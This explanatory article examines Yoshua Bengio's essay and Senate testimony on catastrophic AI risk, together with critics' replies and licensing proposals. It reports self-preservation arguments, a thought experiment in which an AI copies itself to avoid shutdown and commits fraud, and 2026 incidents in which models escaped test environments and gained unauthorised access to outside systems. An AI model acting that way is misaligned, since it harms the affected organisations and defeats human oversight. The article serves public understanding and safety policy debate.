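# Yoshua Bengio's "Government Interventions to Avert Future Catastrophic AI Risks"

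## The essay and the Senate testimony it revises

*Government Interventions to Avert Future Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024) is an essay by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in the journal Harvard Data Science Review. Bengio argues that AI systems close to or above human ability could cause a catastrophe if people use them to do harm or lose control of them. He asks governments for national regulation, international agreements, public money for safety research, and classified research on AI systems that could defend people against dangerous ones. The essay revises his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, the *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023). The testimony contains more specific versions of these requests, including licences for companies with highly capable systems, a worldwide treaty and a network of secure laboratories.

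Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, an academic AI institute in Quebec. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning, the technique of training large artificial neural networks on data.

### From ChatGPT to the Senate

Bengio came late to these worries. In a blog post that followed the testimony, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls reading a draft of *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell about the danger of losing control of superhuman machines. He understood the argument but carried on as before, because human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away and the systems in his own laboratory were too incompetent to feel like a threat.

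When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, he was more impressed by its abilities than reassured by its failures. GPT-4 was then visibly better at slow, deliberate reasoning, an ability he had thought neural networks lacked. He was troubled that so little in its design seemed new, since OpenAI had probably just used more computing power, longer training and more or better data. He had also spent over two years on his own method for closing the reasoning gap, and he began to think that the gap might close soon.

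According to TIME's 2023 profile *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio spoke out in March of that year, weeks before Hinton left Google to give a similar warning. Bengio told TIME that they had reached their conclusions without talking to each other. He also signed an open letter asking for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4.

The Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law heard Bengio on 25 July 2023, together with Russell and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Bengio's written request for regulation "beyond voluntary guidelines" met little resistance from the chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal. In the official record, the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Blumenthal opens by asking for "real laws, enforceable laws". He welcomed the voluntary safety commitments that seven companies had recently made at the White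 House as a start, but described them as "unspecific and unenforceable". He had already concluded that the country needed a regulatory agency, one that would also invest in countermeasures against out-of-control AI, and he listed licensing among the rules he thought both parties might accept. The harder question was whether Congress would legislate at all. The subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, raised it, pointing to years of talk about technology companies and no meaningful bill on the Senate floor.

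### The 2024 version

Harvard Data Science Review published the revised text in its Special Issue 5, "Future Shock: Grappling With the Generative AI Revolution". The issue takes its name from a 1970 book by Alvin Toffler. Queen Mary University of London, which hosted the launch of the issue's policy forum in June 2024, described "future shock" as society's struggle to adapt to very fast change. According to an event notice from UMass Amherst (2023), one question behind the issue was whether the pace of generative AI was putting unsustainable pressure on accepted norms. Bengio's essay fits the theme because much of his case is about institutions that move more slowly than the technology.

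The Harvard Data Science Review Podcast's *Future Shock* (2024) lists Francine Berman, Ralf Herbrich and David Leslie as the editors of the issue. Leslie and Meng's *Future Shock* (2024), the article that shares the issue's title, was co-written by the podcast's host, Xiao-Li Meng, and is dated 1 May 2024 in a library catalogue. The issue came out later than planned, as the notice for Meng and Berman's *Future Shock* panel (2024), held on 14 December 2023, still gave January as its publication date. Bengio's essay is cited with only the year, 2024. On 20 May 2024, *Science* published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), a paper on a related subject with Bengio as first author.

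In the abstract, Bengio describes the essay as "a revised transcription" of the testimony, and the topics come in the same order: the trend in capabilities, the uncertain timeline, the ways things could go wrong, then policy. In the testimony, he asked for "countermeasures" against rogue AI, his term for a powerful AI that pursues harmful goals, but left open what they would be. The most interesting difference is that in the abstract he specifies aligned AI systems that can protect people from bad actors and uncontrolled machines. This is a bolder request because it requires somebody to build a powerful system that is reliably safe, and he had told the senators that no advanced system of the day was demonstrably safe against loss of control.

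In the abstract, Bengio also broadens his concern about the concentration of power. When he discussed access to AI in the testimony, he warned against concentrating power in "a few unelected individuals and/or large profit-driven companies". In the abstract he asks for strong democratic control of powerful AI, whether private owners or governments hold it. He had already said in the testimony that the defensive laboratories should be free of direct government control, but in the abstract he makes this a general principle. The forecast figures, worked examples and long list of policy measures discussed here come from the testimony.

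### What the terms mean

In the testimony, Bengio used "human-level AI" to mean systems "comparable to or stronger than humans on most cognitive tasks". He later treated the phrase as equivalent to artificial general intelligence (AGI), for instance in his 2024 blog post *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. In a statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website, he defined AGI as "generalist and autonomous systems" that match or surpass people in most or all knowledge work. The word "autonomous" makes this a stricter test, since a program could answer exam questions better than any specialist and still be unable to run a project on its own for a month. Superhuman AI means AI that clearly exceeds people on most cognitive tasks.

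Misuse is when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. Misalignment is a gap between what a system pursues and what its operators or society intend. In the testimony, Bengio compares giving an AI system a goal to drafting a contract. No contract can list every circumstance, so a supplier can exploit loopholes while keeping to the letter of the agreement. An AI system may likewise follow the letter of its goal, even if it accurately represents what its designer wants. Misalignment can be minor, as when a chatbot insults a user. Loss of control is the extreme case, in which people can no longer correct or shut down a system that is acting against their intentions.

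### The forecast

Bengio had previously thought human-level AI would plausibly take a few decades to a century. In the testimony he shortened this to "within a few years to a couple of decades" and told the senators that Hinton and LeCun now shared this view. His blog post on changing his mind gives a more precise estimate of "5 to 20 years with 90% confidence", or 2028 to 2043 counting from 2023.

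Bengio was not always consistent about the target or the range. In the TIME profile, the same 5 to 20 years applies to AI that outperforms humans at all tasks, a much harder target than outperforming them at most tasks. In the statement for Schumer, the range for the three prizewinners extends to "a few decades". These differences look more like loose wording than changes of mind, but they are a reason not to treat the forecast as precise to the year.

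The forecast rests on expert judgement, and part of it is hard for an outsider to check. Hinton believed researchers probably already had all the necessary ingredients. Bengio and LeCun thought the field had mostly worked out intuition but was still missing parts of reasoning. Bengio added that his own research led him to believe a breakthrough on the missing parts could be close. In the blog post he concedes that nobody has a mathematical model of how research and politics will unfold, and that AI researchers must reason about such questions more like social scientists, without controlled experiments.

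Bengio answers this weakness with an argument about decisions. He repeats the physicist Leo Szilard's recollection of disagreeing with Enrico Fermi in 1939 about the prospect of a nuclear chain reaction. Fermi, who put the chance at about ten per cent, thought the conservative thing was to play it down, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and prepare. Bengio sides with Szilard on policy. The early end of his range matters most to him because he expects scientists, regulators and international bodies to need much longer than five years to get ready. Someone who rejects the forecast can still accept this reasoning if they give the early dates a real probability and agree that being caught unprepared would be much worse than preparing.

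Bengio did not expect AI to stop at the human level. His premise, stated in slides for a June 2024 talk, *Catastrophic AI risks and the governance of AGI projects*, is that brains are biological machines, so there is no reason to think people cannot build something at least as intelligent. In the testimony, he gives reasons, which he credits to Hinton, why a machine that worked on similar principles to a brain would then surpass human intelligence.

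One advantage is faster learning, because many connected computers can take in different data at the same time and pool what they learn. Bengio's example is ChatGPT, which was trained in a few months on an amount of text that would take a person tens of thousands of lifetimes of daily reading. In the blog post he adds that human speech carries about 39 bits per second. An ordinary one-gigabit network connection carries roughly 25 million times as much. The other advantages are that anyone with the files can copy a trained system, including its internal state, to another computer, and that the system does not age or die.

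The copying and durability points are hard to dispute. The point about learning is less clear-cut, because a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the text that a language model needs. Machines can make up for inefficient learning with volume when data is plentiful, but bandwidth helps much less when each new fact requires a slow experiment. Bengio's argument also assumes machines that already have the principles of human intelligence, so it gives no independent reason to expect human-level AI soon. He does not think AI has to meet that condition in full to be dangerous. In the *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, which the testimony cites, he writes that an AI could be a major threat without surpassing people on every task.

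### How the forecast stands in late 2026

The hearing was three years and a few months ago, so even the forecast's five-year mark is still ahead, and events cannot yet have refuted it. In a February 2026 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Bengio cited growth curves that suggest AI could reach human-level planning much sooner than many people expect.

Bengio told the senators in 2023 that the field still lacked parts of reasoning. Planning is close to what he thought was missing, so progress in planning bears directly on his forecast. It would not be enough to show whether the forecast is right, because his definition of human-level AI covers most cognitive work.

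His later statements that year focused more on AI behaviour than on growth curves. In September, in *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026), he wrote that recent cybersecurity incidents had given "a real-world preview" of losing control of AI. Two days later, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he described agents that had escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks while trying to avoid detection. He told the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of the technology, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026). In comments to a US government advisory committee that refer back to the testimony, Bengio had separately forecast direct threats from misuse within one to three years and loss of control "maybe in as little as 5 years, with great uncertainty". The incidents fall within that five-year span.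 "Preview" is a fair description of them and a weaker claim than "losing control", since they are evidence that agents already escape their limits but not that people are unable to stop them.

Some critics think that predicting when future catastrophes will happen draws attention away from harm already happening. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* quotes the journalist Alex Reisner, who complained that Bengio placed catastrophic harms "three to 10 or 20 years" away and passed over fake videos, chatbots' effect on mental health and the damage to the arts. Reisner was responding to later remarks by Bengio, not to the essay or the testimony. His complaint fits the testimony less well, because there Bengio discusses biased lending software and face recognition that works worse for Black people, and asks for rules that cover both current and anticipated harms.

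### Three recommendations

The testimony makes three recommendations. Governments should adopt binding national and international rules for AI, with independent audits and the power to prohibit dangerous systems. They should greatly expand open research on AI safety and governance. They should also fund research on countermeasures against rogue AI and attackers who use AI, conducted in secure laboratories under multilateral oversight. These countermeasures are needed because, as Bengio wrote in *My testimony in front of the U.S. Senate* on the day of the hearing, "no legislation perfectly protects the public".

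Bengio told the senators that companies had invested heavily in making AI more capable and comparatively little in understanding its risks. He wanted the open research to cover present and future risks and ways to reduce them, with a focus on protecting human rights and democracy. Its results would inform regulations, safety protocols, safer methods of building AI and new institutions. Some of the questions he raises elsewhere in the testimony are technical, such as how to test whether a system is aligned, and others are political, such as who may legitimately decide which values a system should follow. He cited the space programme and nuclear technology to indicate the scale he had in mind, but named no budget. He praised the UK's AI task force as an example of how to begin.

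Bengio recognises that openness has risks. In his account of changing his mind, he admits that he had never thought to ask whether some knowledge could be dangerous. A published method for finding flaws in a safety system helps people who want to break the system as well as those who repair it. In the testimony, he deals with this by proposing to keep safety and governance research open and classify some of the countermeasures, but he offers no rule for a result that belongs in both categories.

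Part of what Bengio asked for now exists in the international report on AI safety that he chairs. Governments announced the report, which is modelled on the UN's climate panel, at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. According to Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), it involves 96 experts, nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. The report gives policymakers a shared, public synthesis of existing research, but it does not fund new experiments. Bengio was still asking for that funding in November 2025, when he told a London audience that state investment in research on AI risks was the "most important project for the future of humanity", as Hersey (2025) reported in *Govt action on AI risks is humanity's most important project, Bengio says*.

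## The case that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe

In the testimony, Bengio argues in ordinary prose, but his case depends on five premises:

1. Competence is separate from goals, so the same abilities can serve a harmless goal or a dangerous one.
2. Nobody can specify a goal so completely that it has no loopholes.
3. A capable system may come to protect its own operation in pursuit of almost any goal that people give it.
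4. If a system has superhuman abilities, nobody can guarantee that it will not do great harm.
5. The possible harm is so large that governments should act before they are certain.

Rejecting one premise does not necessarily defeat the whole argument. For example, a terrorist with a powerful AI system would be dangerous even if the system had no tendency to protect itself.

### Goals and competence

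Bengio points out that a user can replace a harmless goal, such as summarising a report, with a harmful one, such as writing disinformation, by typing a different instruction. Turning a chatbot into an agent is not hard either. AutoGPT, a program from 2023, let a system like ChatGPT act on the internet without a person approving each step. In the FAQ, Bengio cites Chaos-GPT, a joke that showed how somebody could tell such an agent to destroy humanity, although the AI of the day was not competent enough to do it.

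Bengio argues that intelligence and goals can be separated. Some people object that most of us cannot switch off compassion, so perhaps an intelligent machine could not either. Bengio replies that a minority of people do ignore compassion, and that people take on new goals whenever they work for a company. Machines' goals are even easier to change, because researchers routinely change what they reward a learning system for. They can, for example, train one only to win at Go.

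LeCun thinks intelligence and ambition are separate, and he finds this reassuring. In an interview with The Hub (2023), before he debated Bengio in Toronto that June, he said that people seek dominance because evolution made them a hierarchical social species, like baboons and chimpanzees. He argued that orangutans have no such desire and that engineers need not build it into machines. He is right that intelligence does not bring ambition, but by the same reasoning it does not bring kindness either. Bengio's argument also does not need a machine with an instinct to dominate, because a badly chosen goal is enough to make a machine dangerous.

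### Loopholes and self-preservation

Bengio makes his comparison between goals and contracts more exact in his 2024 blog post on objections. He imagines developers giving a system a main goal, G, and a safety specification, S, which describes in ordinary language what the system must not do. If the system can easily achieve G under every interpretation of S, nothing goes wrong. If G and S are in tension, the system has to search for a way to satisfy both, and a powerful search is likely to find a reading of S that satisfies its wording but not its intent. Corporate lawyers find similar loopholes in legislation, and legislators then patch the law. Bengio doubts that people would get many chances to patch a superhuman system's instructions.

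The argument for the self-preservation premise is that a system cannot finish its task if somebody switches it off. Staying on is therefore useful for almost any task, as is gaining more control over its surroundings, so a system could seek both without anyone programming a survival instinct. In the testimony, Bengio mentions the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a ship's computer turns on the crew when they plan to disconnect it.

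This reasoning shows that self-preservation would be useful to an AI, but it doesn't show that a particular system will pursue it. That depends largely on how far ahead the system plans and what its training rewarded. Bengio writes only that the goal "may arise", and he acknowledges that scientists disagree about loss of control. He adds that somebody could create the same danger more simply by deliberately giving an AI the goal of surviving, and he believes a small minority of people would welcome AI overlords.

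LeCun told The Hub that AI safety is "just another engineering problem". He compares AI to the turbojet, which nobody could have made safe in 1930, before the technology existed, but which engineers later made extremely reliable. He expects engineers to start with AI systems much less intelligent than people, run them in isolation and improve them gradually. He also expects them not to build the technology if they cannot make it safe.

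Bengio argues in his FAQ, published two days after the debate, that people can be greedy, malicious or wrong about the danger. In 1945, scientists went ahead with the first atomic bomb test despite uncertainty about whether it could set off a chain reaction and ignite the atmosphere. He also doesn't think people could count on unplugging a dangerous system, because software is easy to copy and those who depend on its services may resist.

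The turbojet comparison works if early failures are small enough to learn from. Bengio partly agrees, writing that society has a chance to adapt if AI improves slowly enough. He worries most that a new algorithm, run on existing computing power, could produce a sudden jump in intelligence. He and LeCun therefore disagree more about how many attempts engineers will get than about whether safe design is possible. LeCun even said that systems like ChatGPT would be "intrinsically unsafe" if they reached human level, though he did not expect them to. He bet that more controllable designs would replace them within five years, by 2028, but the most capable systems of late 2026 are still large language models.

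### Three scenarios

Bengio describes three ways AI could cause major harm, one of which is intentional misuse. A system trained on molecular biology data can help design medicines, but also chemical or biological weapons. Such weapons were possible before AI, but Bengio expects AI to put them within reach of many more people. In his extreme case, an autonomous system orders DNA online and hires people who do not realise they are helping to assemble a pathogen.

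AI can also cause unintended harm when a system used as a tool fails or has a hidden bias. Bengio gives biased lending software as an everyday example. For a catastrophic one, he describes how a subtly misaligned military system could lead people into a terrible decision in a nuclear crisis, because people tend to follow a computer's recommendations even when the computer is fallible.

The remaining scenario is loss of control, which an AI's self-preservation could cause. Bengio lists both intentional and unintentional loss of control in the essay's abstract, so this scenario overlaps with misuse. For example, someone who deliberately releases a self-preserving AI misuses it and also ensures that nobody can control it.

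Bengio expects the senators to wonder how a piece of code could hurt anyone in the physical world. He asks them to imagine a computer with internet access, a bank account and an AI with superhuman abilities, including in programming and cybersecurity. He suggests that this AI might copy itself to other machines so that nobody could shut it down. It might also earn money through fraud or trading, pay people to work for it, recruit organised crime, manipulate an election or design a weapon. He concludes that it is hard to guarantee that any of this is impossible.

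The conclusion follows, but mostly because the thought experiment starts with superhuman ability. It is hard to prove anything impossible for a system defined as better than people at the relevant skills. The thought experiment shows how software could cause physical harm, but not how likely that is.

Bengio's example of an AI hiring unwitting helpers was also weaker than it looked. He links to a news story about GPT-4 hiring a worker through TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs service. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, LeCun's partner in the Toronto debate, had disputed this account a month before the hearing. She told The Hub that a person had suggested using TaskRabbit and typed everything in, and that GPT-4 had no access to the web.

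### Society's defences

Mitchell also thought that the layers of institutions and technology in a modern society would protect it from a sudden shock. LeCun argued similarly that good people outnumber bad ones and are better funded, so they will have the more powerful AI. He pointed to social media companies, which already use AI to take down terrorist propaganda.

In his 2024 post, Bengio replies that a majority of good AIs might still lose if attacking is easier than defending. An attacker can develop a biological weapon in secret and release it suddenly, before defenders have a cure. Human attackers have some reason to hold back, because a pathogen could kill them too, but a rogue AI would not have this reason. This answers the social media example well, because a moderation system that misses one post in a hundred is still useful, but a single missed pathogen could be a disaster.

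The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have a more developed view of society's defences. They regard AI as a "normal technology" whose economic effects arrive slowly, because companies have to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they explain that slow adoption does not settle the question of misuse, since an attacker does not have to wait for organisations. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, not to Bengio.

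Kapoor and Narayanan base their case against alarm on resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For years, software tools that anyone could download have been better than people at finding certain security flaws, and these tools became a standard part of cyber defence. Someone planning a biological attack needs materials, equipment and practical know-how as well as information, and governments can make each of these harder to get. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that attackers had the advantage for a period in the early internet, when teenagers could bring down major websites.

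Bengio also wants better defences, alongside restrictions on AI itself. The history of cybersecurity supports Kapoor and Narayanan's argument as long as society can survive the bad period and learn from it. Their argument here is also about misuse by people, so it applies less to a system that keeps looking for ways around each new defence.

### Replies from Quebec

A panel in Montreal discussed these risks with Bengio on 14 August 2023, three weeks after the hearing. The written version, Obvia's *The Major Risks of Generative AI* (2024), opens with the summary of his testimony, so it is one of the few published responses to that text.

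Jocelyn Maclure, a philosopher at McGill University, doubted that an AI too intelligent to control was imminent or even likely. He thought it quite plausible that some properties of intelligence depend on living cells, and he stressed the role of the body, emotions and will in human thinking. He added that this view doesn't require believing in anything supernatural.

In his 2024 post, Bengio's general answer to such doubts is that the danger depends on what an AI can do, not on whether it thinks as people do. This answers the objections about emotion and will, since a system can pursue a goal that somebody typed in. It does not rule out Maclure's suggestion that some abilities might need a biological body, but that suggestion has become harder to believe about the abilities that matter most here, such as programming and finding security flaws, because machines already have them.

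The legal scholar Caroline Lequesne accepted that the darker scenarios were possible, "even probable", but not yet proven. She worried that governments would sacrifice the present to a hypothetical future and neglect existing harms such as pornographic deepfakes. Bengio has since replied to this kind of objection that nobody asks climate campaigners to keep quiet because child labour also needs attention, and that people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about its future risks both want public oversight. The reply is fair but incomplete, because legislators have limited time and might still choose the wrong priority.

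The panel disagreed much less about policy. Maclure wanted "robust state interventionism," Lequesne praised the EU's approach to AI law, and neither had to believe in rogue AI to support binding rules.

### Four conditions for major harm

Bengio groups the conditions for major harm into four factors and calls them "choke points", because a government that blocks one of them can reduce the danger:

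- **Access** is about who can use or modify a powerful system, and under what rules. Bengio compares this to flying passenger jets, which few people may do.
- **Misalignment** can be a conflict with the operators' intentions or with society's values.
- **Raw intellectual power** depends on algorithms, computing power and data.
- **Scope of actions** is what the system can affect, and how well society can limit the damage. An AI that controls weapons can do more harm than one that controls a building's heating.

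The factors are less independent than they appear in the list. In the thought experiment, the AI starts with an internet connection and a bank account and uses its intelligence to gain much more, so limiting what an AI can act on becomes less effective as the AI gets smarter. Misuse also fits awkwardly under misalignment, because an AI that designs weapons may do exactly what its user wants. Misuse counts as misalignment only because Bengio's definition includes society's values.

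The FAQ contains a rough way to put numbers on the risk. Bengio asks readers to estimate the probability of four statements, assuming that society makes no relevant changes:

- **A:** within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price that a midsize company can afford.
- **B:** if so, someone will intentionally give it a catastrophic goal.
- **C:** if so, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
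- **D:** if B or C happens, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

The risk is then approximately

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, assuming they are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that the probabilities are 50% for A, 60% for B, 50% for C and 80% for D. The middle term is then 80%, and the risk is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 8%. Raising D to 98% cuts the risk to 0.8%.

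The formula makes it easier to see where people disagree. Maclure would give A a low probability, LeCun would give C a low one, and Mitchell would give D a high one. Bengio adds that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the risk by almost the same factor. This is about right if only a handful of people would misuse the technology, but if many thousands would, some of them would still get access.

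### Does a lack of proof justify action?

No AI system in 2023 was demonstrably safe, but this was not evidence that any system was dangerous, so Bengio's case for acting on it depends on the premise about precaution. In his *Journal of Democracy* article "AI and Catastrophic Risk", he counts LeCun's public disagreement as a reason for caution, because he sees it as a sign of great uncertainty about something with very high stakes.

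Bengio argues that the probability of catastrophe is not tiny, in reply to the objection that his case resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible loss is infinite, however small the chance. In a December 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5%. Bengio (2024), in *National and International Security in an AGI Context*, also cites a survey of nearly 3,000 researchers who had published machine-learning papers, in which between 37.8% and 51.4% gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance. These are guesses about something that has never happened, and Bengio agrees that they are not enough to drive policy by themselves, but they are enough to answer the objection.

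Precaution also has drawbacks. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restricting an activity before there is clear evidence of harm needs a stronger justification, especially if resilience could deal with the same risk. Bengio answers concerns about delaying the benefits of AI by arguing that society could accept finding a cure for cancer a bit later if this helped it avoid a catastrophe, though people who are ill now might disagree.

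*Radical Optionality*, a 2026 proposal on the Institute for Law & AI's website, offers a middle position. It starts from deep uncertainty about what transformative AI will be able to do, and recommends building up governments' capacity now because this will take years. A lack of proof that a system is safe is a good reason for research, and for measures that are cheap or easy to reverse, such as independent testing. It is a weaker reason for a ban, which needs some evidence that the system has dangerous abilities or tendencies. Bengio wants to ban powerful systems that are "not convincingly safe". If that meant proven safe, the ban would have covered every advanced system of 2023, by his own assessment.

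### Evidence since 2023

The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026 with contributions from 100 experts, adds to that evidence. According to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio: ‘The ball is in policymakers’ hands’* (2026), the experts found that AI's growing scientific abilities had increased the threat of new biological weapons and that attackers were increasingly using AI in real cyberattacks. They also warned that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes safety test results harder to trust. Bengio told the outlet that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". He chairs the report, so it does not independently confirm his views, but he did not write it alone and it makes no policy recommendations.

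Cases outside the laboratory followed that summer. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. It disclosed a fourth case in September. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic had missed that case in its first search, of 141,000 transcripts, and found no others in a wider search of 481 million.

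In one of the four cases, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) provides enough detail to work through Bengio's four factors:

- **Access:** professional testers were running the model, without the cyber safeguards that come with the released versions. Keeping a system in expert hands did not prevent the incident.
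- **Misalignment:** Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.
- **Raw intellectual power:** the model was skilled enough to act effectively against real targets.
- **Scope of actions:** the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the model to the open internet.

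All four conditions were present to some degree, and the result was an intrusion, not a catastrophe. The false instructions make it harder to judge whether the models were misaligned, since a person told that everything was a simulation might also have been careless. The September assessment is compatible with Anthropic's July explanation, although noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* treats it as a contradiction. The configuration mistake explains how the models reached real systems, and their reasoning helps explain why they continued.

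A separate case from the UK AI Security Institute is harder to attribute to bad configuration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access before the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

The incidents are good evidence for Bengio's premise about loopholes, because the models pursued a task in a way that nobody wanted and the people in charge were wrong about what the models could reach. The incidents are much weaker evidence for his premise about self-preservation. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases and did not report a model resisting shutdown. This is the company's own assessment, but it has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, wide-ranging access to investigate.

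### Concentration of power

While this evidence was accumulating, Bengio changed his list of the main dangers. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) names three new categories of catastrophic risk: destructive chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong actors, and loss of control to rogue AIs. In the testimony, he had described concentration of power as a problem to avoid when regulating access. By December 2025 he listed it as a main risk, and he no longer gave accidents with AI tools their own category.

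The change had begun by April 2024, when Bengio's published written answers for the Quebec dialogue listed excessive concentration of power alongside misuse and loss of control. His worst case was a person, company or government using an advance in AI to gain economic, then political, then military domination. Sonja Solomun, a communication researcher on the same panel, described concentrated power as a central risk that already existed, with a handful of companies making decisions for billions of people. On this subject, Bengio had moved closer to those who worry mainly about present harms.

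Bengio has repeatedly warned that AI could concentrate power. "Intelligence gives power, potentially highly concentrated," he wrote in Time's *We're Not Ready for AI's Risks*, published the same day as the December essay. Two months later he told Transformer that the media and the public paid too little attention to the possibility that companies would use AI to protect monopolies, or that politicians would use it to strengthen their hold on power.

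The new list makes access harder to regulate. Keeping powerful AI away from terrorists and criminals reduces the risk of chaos, but it also leaves the technology with a few companies and governments, the strong actors Bengio now worries about.

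## Regulation, licensing and an international treaty

Licences for the companies and people who work with highly capable AI raise this problem directly. They are one of twelve measures that Bengio lists near the end of the testimony. He says that the measures follow the four factors, but he does not sort them. Several act on more than one factor, but they fit roughly like this:

| Factor | Measures |
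|---|---|
| Access | Licences for companies and people with access to highly capable systems; limits on who can obtain source code and advanced trained models; partly automatic screening of users' requests for dangerous ones |
| Misalignment | Ethics boards in laboratories; documentation and safety analysis at each stage of development; strict rules or bans for designs that might develop goals of their own |
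| Raw intellectual power | Registration of systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power; records of the size and scope of training data |
| Scope of actions | Limits on what AI can do online or with specialised tools; labels on AI-generated content; an identified person behind each social media and email account; monitoring of biotechnology companies |

Some of these measures reach well beyond AI companies. Everyone who uses email or social media would have to register in person with an ID, to make it harder for AI to take over accounts in bulk. This would end most anonymous speech online, an effect that Bengio doesn't discuss.

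Bengio's example of a design that might be banned is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for good results instead of showing it what to do. AI companies now use this method heavily, so a literal ban would cover most of the leading models.

### Licences, registration and disclosure

A disclosure rule requires a company that wants to train a very large model to publish its safety policy, and a registration rule requires it to tell the government about the model. Under either rule, the company can go ahead without permission. Under a licensing rule, it has to wait for permission, which the government can refuse or later withdraw. Legislators have mostly passed disclosure rules since 2023, and much of the new AI law is therefore weaker than what Bengio asked for.

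Registration needs a simple test of which systems matter. Nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before training it, but its developer knows roughly how much computing the training will take. A common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of words or word fragments in the training data. A model with 500 billion adjustable values and 40 trillion word fragments would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. That is just above 10²⁶, the level at which President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the government. Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, prepared for a Senate forum that December, called the order an important first step but noted that it imposed no controls. President Donald Trump revoked it in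 January 2025.

In the testimony, Bengio wants developers to document their safety analysis before training, before deployment and afterwards, and to have independent auditors examine it. Governments would use criminal law to restrict or prohibit systems with dangerous capabilities. He wants AI to receive closer scrutiny than the pharmaceutical, transport and nuclear industries do.

In the December statement, Bengio argued that the developer of a potentially catastrophic system should have to show that the system is safe before fully training it, and again before deploying it, much as a drug company has to show that a medicine is safe. He thought it would be a mistake to leave the government to find the dangers, because companies that bear the burden of proof have a reason to pay for safety research. He also wanted a one-way off-switch that the regulator could trigger, in case a developer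 was unscrupulous or was earning too much from a system to turn it off.

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell examine whether regulators could approve frontier AI as they approve medicines, on the basis of experiments, and conclude that a simple version of this system would suit it badly. A medicine is a fixed substance that doctors give for a known purpose, while users can connect a model to new tools and put it to thousands of uses. Proving that a model is safe before it is fully trained is harder still, because developers would have to rely on smaller or partly trained versions, which may lack the finished model's dangerous abilities.

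Bengio asks for evidence that a system is "sufficiently safe" and admits that perfect safety may never be possible to guarantee. This is more workable than the testimony's ban on anything "not convincingly safe", but it leaves the regulator to decide how much risk is acceptable. The off-switch is his backup, but it would not work on a stolen or downloaded copy.

American constitutional law also makes regulation harder. According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), the First Amendment may give algorithms and their outputs some protection, though not enough to rule out regulation. Due process also requires the government to define when a developer gains a legal interest in its model. A licensing law would have to settle this before a regulator could safely withdraw a licence.

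### Would licensing work?

Kapoor and Narayanan argue against licensing on practical grounds in a 2023 article, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They were answering OpenAI and others who had proposed it, not Bengio. They say malicious developers would ignore the law, so a government would have to monitor data centres for unlicensed training, and more of them as training became cheaper.

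They pointed out that the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in about eight and a half years. They estimated that somebody could already train Falcon, then one of the best open language models, for less than $1 million. They thought licensing would "at most, buy a few years of time".

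By 2026, they thought it would achieve even less. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they estimated that publicly available models were only a few months behind the best ones. To keep dangerous abilities from spreading, a government would need to restrict open models and perhaps even paid access to closed ones. They ask supporters of such measures where they would stop, and whether they would also restrict the movement of researchers.

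The usefulness of licensing depends on the danger. If an AI is dangerous once it can help design a pathogen, cheaper training will eventually give many people that ability, and licensing only delays this. In cybersecurity, an attacker's advantage depends more on what defenders have at the time, so even a delay of a few months can be useful. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that evaluating models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

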